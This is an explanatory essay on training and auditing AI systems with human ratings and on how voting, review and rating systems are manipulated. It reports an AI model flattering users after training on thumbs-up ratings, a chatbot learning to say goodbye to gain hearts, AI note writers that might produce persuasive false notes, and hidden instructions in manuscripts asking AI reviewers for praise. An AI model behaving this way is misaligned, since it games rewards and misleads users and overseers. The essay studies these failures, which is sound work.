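Giving acceptance the same weight in every case is hard to justify. It is valuable evidence when there are only two or three votes, because the asker has usually tried the answer. But it is one person's experience, so it should matter less once hundreds of others have had the chance to try both the accepted answer and the alternative. It should also count for less on questions that nobody can settle by running code, because someone who asks why an empire fell, for example, can judge only whether the answer sounds right.

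Developers could base the bonus on evidence. They could take a few hundred questions on which the asker and the voters preferred different answers, have programmers run both answers, and count how often the asker's choice worked and how often the voters' choice did. If the accepted answers worked no more often than the voters' choices, there would be no reason to give accepted answers a bonus.

Askell and colleagues first trained a reward model on these pairs, along with pairs from Reddit and Wikipedia, and then on a much smaller set of comparisons for a particular task. The first round of training significantly improved their larger models when they had only 500 task-specific comparisons, but helped less when they had 5,000.

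Researchers got better results by discarding part of the voters' ranking. They labeled the winning answer good and the losing answer bad, instead of teaching the model that one beat the other. With 500 comparisons, this raised accuracy on the final tasks by about 5 percentage points. Their explanation is that a ranking learned from one website's voters may conflict with the ranking needed elsewhere, so the model has to unlearn it. In an experiment with made-up symbols, a model that practiced on a badly scrambled ranking did worse than one that didn't practice at all.

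### Asking Wikipedia's editors directly

The same researchers took 1.4 million pairs of texts from Wikipedia, using cases where an editor had undone an edit as suspected vandalism. In each pair, they recorded the restored text as better than the text it replaced. These pairs can help a model recognize vandalism, but they contain little information about how to choose between two competent versions of a paragraph.

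Reverts without a stated reason are harder to interpret, because editors undo edits for many reasons besides damage. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor who removed vandalism, only for the vandal to keep undoing the removal. Revert-Risk, a newer Wikimedia Foundation model trained on past reverts, wrongly predicted that the editor's removal was damaging.

Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench to collect deliberate labels instead. It adds a form to the page where patrollers already compare the old and new versions of an article. An editor marks the edit as damaging or not, judges whether its author acted in good faith, and can say how confident they are. The first editor's answer becomes the edit's primary label, which anyone may change. If an editor disagrees with it, the software suggests a discussion. Wikibench never sets the primary label by majority vote, because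 Wikipedia's editors don't settle disputes that way. It also keeps each editor's own label, even after the group agrees on a different one.

Twelve editors used Wikibench for a week and labeled most of the 757 edits in the resulting dataset at least twice. When labels conflicted, the edit was probably ambiguous if the editors were unsure, but if they were confident, they probably wanted different things. In one such case, an edit had split up a link. Some editors called it damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the text easier to read. A majority vote would have hidden which kind of disagreement it was, and developers need to know because more evidence may settle an ambiguous case but won't settle a difference in taste.

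The researchers also compared Wikibench with an older tool in which one editor labeled each edit alone. The two tools produced different labels for 33 of 90 edits. Five other editors then discussed those 33 without seeing the earlier labels, and their conclusions tended to match Wikibench's. The test was small, but it suggests that discussion brought the labels closer to what other editors would decide.

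The choice of labels changed which AI model looked better. Revert-Risk's developers reported that it predicted reverts better than the older ORES in almost all cases. But ORES did better on the Wikibench labels. Given one damaging and one harmless edit, ORES would rate the damaging one as riskier about 84% of the time, compared with 79% for Revert-Risk. Each model did better on the kind of verdict it had learned from, which was reverts for Revert-Risk and editors' labels for ORES. Aaron Halfaker co-wrote both the main paper on ORES and the Wikibench study. The result shows that reverts and deliberate labels measure different things, but 12 editors are too few to show which model the whole community would prefer.

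Deliberate labels are also expensive. The researchers offered each editor $150, or about $2.40 per edit in the dataset. At that price, 1.4 million labels would cost over $3 million, whereas the reverts cost nothing. Deliberate labels are therefore easier to afford for testing a model than for training one from scratch.

### A dataset that volunteers wrote

Volunteers have also created training data from scratch. For OpenAssistant, an open project to create a chatbot, more than 13,500 people wrote both sides of imaginary conversations and rated each other's work. They produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023).

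The project split the work into small tasks, so a volunteer who left after five minutes still contributed something. One person wrote an opening request, others checked it for spam, and several people, playing the chatbot, wrote competing replies, which others ranked from best to worst. Writing requests was so popular that the organizers held a lottery to decide which ones to continue. More than 52,000 requests were still in the lottery when the organizers released the data.

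The organizers merged conflicting rankings with a version of Tideman's method, a voting system that compares the replies two at a time. It accepts the clearest majority results first and skips any later result that would create a circle, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. This produces a single ranking, which doesn't show whether the raters nearly all agreed or were almost evenly split.

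Moderation resembled Stack Exchange's. Volunteers earned points for each task, but they received many of those points only if others later ranked their replies highly, and they could lose points for spam. The software removed messages that several people flagged as spam, and human moderators reviewed reports of problems such as hate speech or personal information. A "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints against them helped the few moderators oversee thousands of users.

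Kilcher and colleagues used an automated toxicity detector to check the results on about 75,000 messages. The 3,422 deleted messages scored higher than the retained ones, averaging 1.97% for obscenity compared with 0.57%. But even the deleted messages scored low on average, so a filter based on the detector would have missed many of them. Moderators may have removed some for factual mistakes or bad grammar, and deleting a message also deleted every reply to it.

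The volunteers were an unusual group. Of the 270 who answered a survey, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. A few enthusiasts also did much of the work, so their tastes count heavily in the rankings. A developer could limit this by capping how many rankings each person contributes to the training set.

Training on the rankings gave mixed results. One version of the chatbot with reward training did better in chat comparisons than a similar version without it, but scored lower on a coding test (0.15 compared with 0.20). OpenAI had reported larger and more consistent gains from the same method. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the gains differed partly because OpenAI's raters had ranked outputs from the model it was training, while OpenAssistant's had ranked replies that people wrote. A reward model trained only on human writing may be poor at detecting the mistakes that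 AI models make. This also limits the use of Stack Exchange and Wikipedia archives, which are mostly human writing.

### Rewarding notes that both sides like

Community Notes has many verdicts on AI writing from raters in different political camps. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed using those ratings to train AI note writers, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Several of them work on Community Notes at X.

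Under the proposal, a reward model would predict how different kinds of raters would judge a draft. The developers would put these predicted ratings into the bridging formula and use the resulting helpfulness score as the reward. In the earlier example, this reward would favor note B, which both camps liked, over note A, which had more "helpful" ratings overall.

The most serious risk Li and colleagues describe is that the model might learn to write persuasive, neutral-sounding notes that are wrong. As models improve, they may also get better at assembling impressive evidence for a false claim. Bridging offers little protection, because an error that neither camp recognizes does not reduce either camp's support for the note.

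A second risk is that notes will become bland, since a note is more likely to please everyone if it avoids saying anything that might annoy someone. Early evidence is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. In Li and Bakker's experiment, raters rejected 1.1% of the AI notes and 4.1% of the human ones, but they also approved a smaller share of the AI notes. The AI notes had fewer ratings, which may explain both differences. Li and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes that try a new style or approach.

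They also worry that human writers will lose interest and that raters will have too much to read. To help raters see past polished writing, they propose having one AI model attack a note and another defend it before a person decides. This could expose a misused source if the attacking model opens the source and the rater reads the exchange.

Miller and colleagues describe how X has put part of the idea into practice with CN Grok, a version of its Grok model trained further on Community Notes data to improve its research, judgment and presentation. X's bot generates up to three drafts each with CN Grok and the ordinary Grok. A smaller model trained on past ratings and note statuses picks the best draft from each. If both drafts pass the later filters, the bot always submits CN Grok's but only sometimes submits the ordinary Grok's.

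The smaller model predicts whether raters will think that a note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. This is useful, but a false note can also meet both criteria. As AI writes more of the notes, a growing share of the rated notes in the archive will be text generated to get high ratings.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning from community feedback, but takes its verdicts from experts' behavior, in the form of citations. The researchers built 720,341 pairs of scientific papers and treated the more-cited paper in each pair as better. Both papers came from the same field and period, which removes the advantage that older answers have under the Stack Exchange rule. Training raised one model's accuracy at picking the more-cited paper from 69.7% to 82.7%. The researchers then used that model to reward another model for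 proposing research ideas.

In one example, the judging model preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly because algorithms tend to stay in use longer. That is a sensible reason to predict more citations, but it isn't evidence that the algorithm works. A model rewarded for such predictions may learn to choose fashionable subjects.

### Where are the notes that confirm a post?

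Community Notes data also has a large gap. Contributors often write notes saying that a post is accurate, but these notes almost never keep "helpful" status. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, counted 3.13 million notes and found that 19.6%, or about 614,000, confirmed the post. Only two of these had kept that status, both from the 2021 pilot, compared with 267,538 notes that called a post misleading.

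This is because X's scoring code gives "helpful" status only to notes that call a post misleading, not because raters disliked the confirming notes. On posts that users had asked Grok to check, 60.6% of the ratings for confirming notes were "helpful", compared with 50.0% for critical ones. Across all posts since 2023, confirming notes did worse than critical ones by only a few percentage points.

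X stopped giving any status to confirming notes in March 2022, explaining that raters often said such posts didn't need a note. It later allowed these notes other statuses, but not "helpful". But Wack and Warren found that in 2022, raters said a note wasn't needed in only 11.2% of their unhelpful ratings of confirming notes, compared with 49.4% for critical notes. Readers may still have little use for a note under an accurate post that nobody doubts.

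People also doubt many accurate posts. Of 19,042 posts that users asked Grok about and on which it gave a clear verdict, Grok judged 51.4% to be true. Grok can be wrong, but the estimated share barely changed when the researchers had another AI system check a sample. Nearly 90% of the posts that Grok judged true had no note of any kind.

A developer who trained a model on note statuses would therefore give it about 614,000 confirming notes, only two of which succeeded. The model would probably learn that a good note always finds fault. X's model for choosing posts has the same problem because it learns to predict which posts will get a helpful note. Under X's rule, these are almost always posts that contributors consider misleading.

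Professional fact-checkers' archives are no better balanced. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organizations rated a claim as true. Fact-checkers have good reason to concentrate on claims that look false, but a model trained on their verdicts may underestimate how likely claims are to be true. Suppose a piece of evidence is four times as likely to turn up if a claim is true as if it is false. If half of all claims like it are true, finding that evidence raises the claim's chance of being true to 80%. A model that had learned a base rate of 8% would put the chance at about 26%.

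Developers can avoid some of this by training on the individual ratings that X also publishes, which include approval of confirming notes. They can also collect positive verdicts themselves. When Niwa and colleagues audited chatbot answers, they recorded claims that the sources supported as well as claims that the sources contradicted.

Scholarpedia has the opposite gap, because its public record shows approvals much more fully than refusals. Its published articles would give a model good expert writing to train on, but very little that experts had rejected. Scholarpedia is also too small to use as anything except a set of exemplary answers.

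### More hearts, and more goodbyes

Meta has tested training a chatbot on its users' approval. Meta AI users can press on a message to add a heart, called a "love" reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. They combined it with a second model based on expert raters' preferences for helpful answers and a third that penalized unsafe answers.

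Researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to love reactions, then assigned real users to them at random.

| | No weight on love | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

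The 28% gain is small in absolute terms. Only about one message in 1,000 got a heart to begin with, so the chatbot received roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages, while the change in training affected the other messages too. The true figure for the 9.7% gain could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%.

The model learned to say goodbye whether or not the user wanted to leave, because people often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. When one person typed gibberish, the version trained with the most weight on hearts said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

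Han and colleagues chose the signal carefully. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts, where 1 is perfect. They also checked that the reward model wasn't simply giving long answers higher scores. Yet it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. It predicted hearts very well, but people seldom give hearts for accuracy or for a justified refusal.

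The expert and safety models limited the damage but did not prevent it. With a weighted mix, a developer can still end up with a model that gets more hearts but is less helpful. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer is helpful enough. A cheerful goodbye to someone who had just asked a question would then earn nothing. This should work better than adjusting the weights, as long as the helpfulness model can detect an unwanted goodbye.

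### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people, supported their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

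OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the flattery worse in some cases. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, its account does not show how much the ratings contributed.

The update had passed several reviews before its release, and they gave conflicting results:

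| Source of the verdict | Result | Why it missed the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs up and down, used in training | Sometimes favored agreeable answers | People may enjoy being told they are right |
| OpenAI's standard tests | Generally good | None of the tests required for release measured flattery |
| A trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version | It measured whether people liked the answers and how they used the chatbot, not whether the answers were good for them |
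| Expert testers who talked with the model | Some felt it was "slightly off" | They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name flattery as the problem |

OpenAI relied on favorable numbers despite a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call". A larger trial would probably not have helped if most people enjoy flattery.

Time may also have mattered, because someone who presses thumbs-up seconds after reading an answer can't yet know whether the advice was good. A compliment is pleasant once, but a user who hears every day that all their plans are brilliant may eventually make a bad decision. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

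The expert testers, by contrast, spent a long time with each new model and compared its behavior with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage flattery, so they had a standard other than their own enjoyment. But their warning was vague, and this is only one case. Testers may have felt uneasy about other updates that turned out to be harmless, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often that happened.

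OpenAI has since promised to add tests for flattery and to hold back a model over concerns about its behavior, even when user trials look good. It also plans to give more weight to expert testers' impressions. To find out how much weight those impressions deserve, OpenAI could ask testers to write down exactly what bothers them before they see other results, then compare those notes with the problems users report after release.

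## How can each kind of review be gamed, and what resists it?

OpenAI made its chatbot flattering by accident, and the users who pressed thumbs-up were giving their honest opinion. Other people deliberately try to get a particular verdict, whether or not the work deserves it. They may pose as several people, trade votes, organize campaigns, wear reviewers out, or win over the few experts whose approval counts.

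### One artist in 335 languages

In late 2024, David Woodard, a little-known American artist, had Wikipedia articles in more languages than any other subject. Grnrchst (2025), in *The article in the most languages*, found that established editors had started only six of the 335 articles. A network of as many as 200 accounts, along with people editing without an account, had created the rest over more than a decade. Grnrchst came to believe that Woodard or someone close to him ran the network. Wikipedia volunteers later investigated and confirmed that the main accounts were connected, but this does not prove who was behind them.

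Many of the articles were short and apparently machine-translated, in languages whose Wikipedias have few active editors. A volunteer on the small Tumbuka edition felt "hope and joy" at gaining another native speaker, then learned that the account was a sockpuppet. In March 2019 an editor asked the user of the most prolific account about the translations, and almost no new articles appeared until 2021. Later articles came from accounts that each seemed to belong to a different newcomer.

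The cleanup was much faster. Volunteers with powers across all editions deleted 235 articles after a preliminary report, and local editors dealt with many of the others. A month after the full report, 20 were left. Public edit histories made this possible, but they had been available for the whole decade before somebody became suspicious and went through hundreds of pages.

Paid editing can be harder to spot. Inquirer's *Wikipedia blocks accounts linked to paid edits* reports that in 2015 Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts linked to undisclosed paid work, and editors deleted 210 articles those accounts had created. More recently, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that the London firm Portland Communications had hired middlemen to alter its clients' pages without disclosing it (Wilmot, in *To put it simply, it’s hard to publish misinformation on Wikipedia*). Small edits can do more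 for a client than a new article. Alberto Fittarelli, quoted in Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), said that small edits make a story credible because people hardly notice them. Wikipedia requires paid editors to declare themselves, but the rule doesn't stop editors who ignore it.

Software can help investigators find linked accounts. In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) collected 23,610 past sockpuppet investigations and trained a model to recognize a person's style from the short comments editors attach to their edits. In tests, 69% of the edits the model flagged came from sockpuppets, and it found 71% of the sockpuppets' edits.

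Those figures would look worse in everyday use, where sockpuppets make a smaller share of edits than the roughly one-third in the test. The results imply that the model wrongly flagged roughly 16% of innocent edits. At that rate, if sockpuppets made only 50 of every 1,000 edits, the model would catch about 35 of them and wrongly flag about 155 innocent ones. Raszewski and De Kock conclude that the model cannot replace human investigators, though it could suggest which accounts they should examine.

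Stricter identity checks would make extra accounts harder to create, but some people have good reasons for a second account, such as protecting themselves when they write about dangerous political subjects. Wikipedia has been moving toward more privacy. In November 2025, the English edition was due to start showing the IP addresses of people who edit without logging in only to administrators and approved users (Bri, Soni and HaeB (2025), *Board shuffles, LLM blocks increase, IPs are going away*). An IP address identifies an internet connection and often gives a rough location. Under rules updated that December, those who can see the addresses may use them only to deal with vandalism, harassment and other violations (Sifaoui (2025), *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*).

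This protects honest editors, but Grnrchst had relied on such addresses, many of them in Prague, to connect the edits. A volunteer without special access would now find that harder. Even with the addresses, investigators seldom learn an editor's name. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Investigate Wikipedia* usually found it difficult to link an editor to a real person.

### Votes among friends

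On Stack Overflow, users who collect reputation points can gain power over other people's posts, so friends have a reason to vote for one another. Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues (2021), in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow*, read 1,697 user posts about such problems. They identified six kinds of abuse, including needless edits made to earn points, revenge downvotes, and groups suspected of closing a particular person's questions. Users most often complained about voting rings, whose members upvote one another's posts.

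The researchers then built software to look for rings among 21,072 users who had answered each other's questions. The most accurate version flagged 111 people in small groups that dealt mainly with one another. About 73% of them had lost reputation at some point because Stack Overflow had canceled votes for their posts. The figure was only 7% for users flagged by a simpler method, which picked out anyone whose reputation had risen more than average, but the researchers checked just three months of those users' histories.

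A canceled vote is imperfect evidence of cheating. Stack Overflow also removes votes when the voter asks to delete their account, so some of the 73% may have done nothing wrong. Some of the other 27% may belong to rings the company missed. The study used data from 2018 and can't show how common rings were across the site.

Every day, Stack Overflow's software cancels votes when one person has voted on many of another's posts within a short time. One user lost 1,820 points this way in a day, nearly enough to edit anyone's posts without approval. The software also cancels honest votes from readers who like one answer and then upvote everything else its author wrote. Because Stack Overflow does not publish who voted for whom, outsiders cannot check how often this happens.

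People also cheat as reviewers. Some approved everything to collect Stack Overflow's reviewing badges, until audit items began to catch them. In the month or so before the audits began, reviewers approved obvious spam. One user wrote in a 2014 answer on Stack Exchange's discussion site that nearly everyone who approved everything either stopped reviewing or returned from a suspension as a good reviewer.

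That opinion is informed but includes no figures. Only moderators and company staff can see the full audit results, according to another Stack Exchange guide. A yearly summary from Server Fault, the network's site for system administrators, lists 13 users banned from reviewing in 2020. Ordinary users completed 6,044 reviews of suggested edits alone that year. The low number of bans could mean that most reviewers were careful or that the audits were easy to pass.

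### Voting a note down

Community Notes makes it hard for one side to publish a note by sheer numbers, but keeping a good note hidden may be easier. In March 2025, a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note corrected the channel's own post on X about Jacqueline Kennedy. X had displayed the note about three hours after someone proposed it, and roughly a day later it lost its "helpful" status. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025), a report by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, found at least 20 other similar requests from this channel or another.

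The timing is suspicious but does not prove the campaign worked. Notes also lose their status when ordinary contributors disagree, and nobody outside X knows how many of the subscribers could rate notes. CJR does not say how many of the other notes disappeared.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published scoring code on simulated ratings to find out how many hostile raters the system could withstand. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread among notes and raters much as they are on X. The researchers set each note's true helpfulness in advance, so they could count the code's mistakes exactly.

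The researchers then had some raters mark down helpful notes that leaned toward one side. When these hostile raters made up about 20% of all raters, the program published almost none of the helpful notes they targeted. Notes leaning the other way were barely affected. Fewer hostile raters were needed if the honest raters were polarized or chose notes mainly from one side. Across the conditions tested, between 5% and 19% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

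X has a filter that ignores people whose ratings often disagree with the final verdicts. It worked well in the simulation while hostile raters were rare. Once there were enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings began to match those verdicts, and the filter no longer removed them. Any filter that grades raters by how often they agree with the majority has the same weakness. Grading them on audit items answered by outside experts would avoid it, because hostile raters can't change those answers by voting.

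The program also failed to publish around 40% of helpful notes when everyone was honest, even in fairly calm conditions. It missed only 1.3% when all 2,000 raters judged every note, so much of the problem comes from having too few ratings. Having few ratings also makes a note easier to suppress.

The simulation uses invented raters and represents each one's bias with a single number, although real people differ in many ways at once. Truong and colleagues reply that X's own formula makes the same assumption, so this should have been an easy test for it. The hostile raters also recognize helpful notes perfectly, which real ones would not. No one in the simulation notices the campaign, whereas on X a disputed note may attract new raters.

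The 5% to 20% figure also assumes that hostile raters are scattered across the whole program. X had about 1.15 million raters in the researchers' data, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 people. Real attackers would concentrate on the notes they cared about and could be far fewer. The figure may therefore overstate the danger to the whole system, while single notes may be more vulnerable than it implies.

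*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and X, found that a coordinated group could also make a note appear to have support from both sides when it did not. X has since added defenses. It does not display a note if the score from raters whom X asked to judge it differs too much from the note's overall score. X also looks for accounts that rate in unusually similar ways, and checks whether a note would still score well without the most active raters.

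### The best of 27 models

A company can gain an advantage in public votes on AI models even without fake votes. LMArena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed models the same question and vote for the better answer. AI companies often cite its rankings when they release a model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the site favored a few large companies. Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4, and companies could withhold disappointing results. The researchers also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%.

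Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and luck typically moves each score up or down by 10 points. The best score will be about 20 points too high on average. If the company publishes only that score, it will seem to have built a better model than it has.

LMArena replied that the paper contained errors and misleading claims. It said every company could submit models for testing, and that it published scores only for released models. It also objected that the researchers' simulation treated real differences between models as luck. If one version really is better, choosing it is ordinary product development.

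The effect of luck should fade as visitors cast new votes on the released model. But the winning version may be the one whose style pleases voters most, and new votes won't correct for that. This risk was visible by April 2025, when Meta promoted the high ranking of a Llama 4 version that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it had released. LMArena changed its rules afterward, and the released version ranked far lower.

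The dispute over data is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues found that training on LMArena data could raise a model's score on a related test by up to 112%. An AI judge scored that test, so the gain in visitors' votes might be much smaller. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the rankings.

A voting site could require companies to say in advance which version they intend to release, or publish the score of every version they test. Either rule would remove most of the advantage from lucky results. But companies might then test fewer experimental models in public, and researchers would lose some information about what people like.

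### More work than reviewers can do

Large amounts of AI text use up reviewers' time even if nobody intends to manipulate anything. In October 2025, Bri and colleagues reported that the number of Wikipedia edits by accounts blocked for using language models was doubling about every 100 days. At that rate it would grow more than twelvefold in a year. This overstates the growth in AI text if editors were also getting better at recognizing it or more willing to block people for it. But each block still took somebody's time, and a tired patroller is more likely to miss a paid editor's small change.

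Wikipedia's ban on most AI-written text and X's quotas for AI note writers both save reviewers' time. The ban shuts out some good work, while quotas mean good new writers take longer to get established. Quotas also depend on identity checks, because someone who can easily open 20 accounts gets 20 quotas.

Reviewers could also require contributors to quote the passage that supports each claim, then search the source for that passage instead of reading the whole document. This would have exposed many of the unsupported claims that Wiki Education found. But honest contributors would need longer to write an article, and some would give up.

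Expert review is also short of time. The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* argues that when most researchers refuse to review, a small group with a shared misconception can have a large influence. It suggests researchers need to accept at least half of the review requests they receive.

For example, suppose a field has 100 qualified reviewers, and ten of them share a mistaken belief and always agree to review. If the other 90 accept a fifth of requests, the ten make up 10 of the 28 available reviewers. A randomly chosen panel of three would then include at least two of them about 28% of the time, even if they didn't coordinate or know one another. This would fall to 8% if the others accepted half of requests, and to 3% if they accepted all of them.

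### Winning over the gatekeeper

Computer scientist Michael Littman's *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021) describes groups of researchers who arranged to review one another's conference papers and recommend accepting them. Reviewers are supposed to be anonymous and independent, so the other people judging a paper would see only an enthusiastic expert. Nobody has a reliable count of such groups, because everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet.

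Conferences often let reviewers say which papers they would like to read. This helps match papers with experts, but it also helps friends get assigned each other's work. Jecmen and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed assigning papers partly at random. On data from past conferences, they could limit any reviewer's chance of getting a particular paper to 50% while preserving more than 90% of the quality of the matches. A stricter limit would make collusion less likely to succeed but send more papers to people who know less about them.

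Authors can also try to manipulate the AI systems that reviewers use. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions for AI systems to give a positive review in 17 research manuscripts from 14 universities in eight countries. One professor defended the practice as a check on lazy reviewers who hand their work to AI. But a fair check would only reveal that a reviewer had used AI, without requesting a positive review.

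The 17 manuscripts show that some authors tried this, but not that it worked. Organizers can easily compare the text in a file with what appears on the page, though this may flag harmless formatting. They also need a person to read the paper, because visible text might influence an AI reviewer too. The same precaution applies when a developer uses one model to check another's outputs. The checker should judge any instructions in an output as part of that output, not follow them.

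### What each defense buys

| Defense | Works best against | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of raters | Groups that choose a target together | Bias shared by much of the population | More requests to raters, and sometimes less expertise |
| Audit items | Careless or automatic approval | People who judge dishonestly only on a few cases | Time spent on known answers, and unfair failures |
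| Delay before a verdict takes effect | Sudden bursts of votes | Patient campaigns | Late corrections |
| Public logs | Long-running networks and repeated favoritism | Private arrangements, and records nobody reads | Loss of privacy, and information for manipulators |
| Identity checks | One person with many accounts | Real people acting together | Exclusion of people who cannot or dare not identify themselves |

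Random assignment is the best defense against a campaign like the one on Telegram. Suppose 500 of a channel's followers are among 100,000 eligible raters. If people choose what to rate, all 500 can rate the same note. If the program instead picks 50 raters at random for each note, it will choose an average of one follower for every four notes. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X drew on a random 1% of accounts for each note, manipulators would need about 100 times as many accounts.

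Choosing raters at random would help much less in the situation that Truong and colleagues simulated. If 20% of all raters are hostile, a random group of 50 will include about ten of them. Identity checks would not help if the hostile raters are real people with one account each. For questions of fact, the developer would need a source of answers that does not depend on the raters, such as a calculation or an expert's check.

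Volunteers may also ignore random requests, so X still lets people rate whatever they like and uses the random sample as a check. An AI developer that pays its raters can assign every task at random. That would lose little on general questions, but a legal question should go to a randomly chosen lawyer.

Delay is harmful when errors spread quickly. Notes on X prevent few reposts once a post is a day old, so waiting an extra day to guard against manipulation would lose most of a correction's benefit. A developer preparing training data can usually wait a week and look for suspicious patterns before using the votes.

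### Who benefits from open data?

Because X's code and ratings are public, Truong and colleagues could test the system without special access, and Selvam and colleagues could find a weakness that X then addressed. Four of the seven people behind the second study work on Community Notes, but outsiders can examine the same data. Manipulators can study it too, and Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that X could not hinder them much without becoming less transparent.

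Secrecy also makes it harder for outside researchers to study gaming. Truong and colleagues tested X's system because Meta and TikTok did not give researchers access to their data or code. The published evidence of weaknesses in Community Notes is therefore mostly about X, but this doesn't mean that Meta's and TikTok's versions are safer. On Stack Overflow, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues had to guess at voting rings from public answers and canceled votes, because the company withholds the records that would show them directly.

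Open data carries another risk when the votes rank AI models. A company can train its next model on the published votes and questions, and that model may score better without becoming more useful in general. Sharing the data with every company at the same time makes the competition fairer but doesn't remove this problem, so the site also needs new questions that no company has seen.

An organization can publish the scoring rules and total counts immediately, release individual ratings once a verdict is final, and let independent auditors see the private records before then. This would let the auditors look for linked accounts without exposing every rater to the public. But if the organization alone chooses the auditors, outsiders have to trust its choice. Keeping the audit items secret is easier to justify, because they stop working once raters know the answers. The organization can publish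 the items after retiring them, so that outsiders can check whether the answers were right.

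## How could the layers be combined to audit a model?

An auditor who has protected each layer against manipulation still has to decide which answers each layer will check. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000,000 answers a day, and 10,000 of them (1%) are seriously wrong. A first layer, which might consist of users, volunteers or another model, flags 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the rest.

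That makes 8,000 correct flags and 49,500 false alarms, so only 14% of the 57,500 flags point to a real error. Experts can read 2,000 answers a day. Even this would take about 143 experts at the pace implied by Niwa and colleagues' audit, about 14 answers per person per day.

### Which 2,000 flags?

If the experts picked flags at random, they would find about 278 errors a day, less than 3% of the total. Ranking the flags by possible harm would turn up worse errors, though not necessarily more of them. Suppose 4,000 of the flagged answers could lead to serious injury or financial ruin, and 14% of those are wrong. The experts would find about 278 dangerous errors by reading 2,000 of these answers, compared with about 19 if they read flags at random. But the ranking has to be good, and a program that sorts by keyword may rate a question like "can I take these two together?" as harmless.

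The auditor could also send flags to experts by subject, since a tax lawyer is more likely than a chemist to recognize bad tax advice. Sorting them this way makes the verdicts more trustworthy but leaves some queues much longer than others. If a tenth of the flags concern law and lawyers can read only 100 answers a day, they will review fewer than 2% of the legal flags.

Another option is to have a second layer check the flagged answers and pass on only those it also flags. How much this helps depends on whether the two layers make the same mistakes. In the table, the independent second layer again flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of good ones. A second layer similar to the first flags 90% of the errors the first layer caught, but also repeats half of the first layer's false alarms.

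| Second layer | Real errors passed on | False alarms passed on | Errors found in 2,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,000 | 49,500 | 278 |
| Independent of the first | 6,400 | 2,475 | 1,442 |
| Similar to the first | 7,200 | 24,750 | 451 |

An independent second layer makes the experts five times as productive, but it also drops 1,600 real errors that the first layer had caught. For the most dangerous subjects, a single flag should therefore be enough to send an output to the experts.

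### Reading answers that nobody flagged

The first layer missed 2,000 serious errors, and the experts can't find any of them by reviewing only flagged answers. They should therefore spend part of their time reviewing answers chosen at random from the whole million, without knowing which ones the first layer flagged.

Suppose they read 400 random answers and find four serious errors. The best estimate of the error rate is 1%, but with so few errors the true rate could be roughly 0.4% to 2.5%, or 4,000 to 25,000 bad answers a day. After 30 days at that rate, they would have read 12,000 answers and found about 120 errors, which narrows the range to 0.8% to 1.2%. They could then check how many of the 120 the first layer had flagged. If it had flagged 96, it was catching 80% of errors, give or take about seven percentage points.

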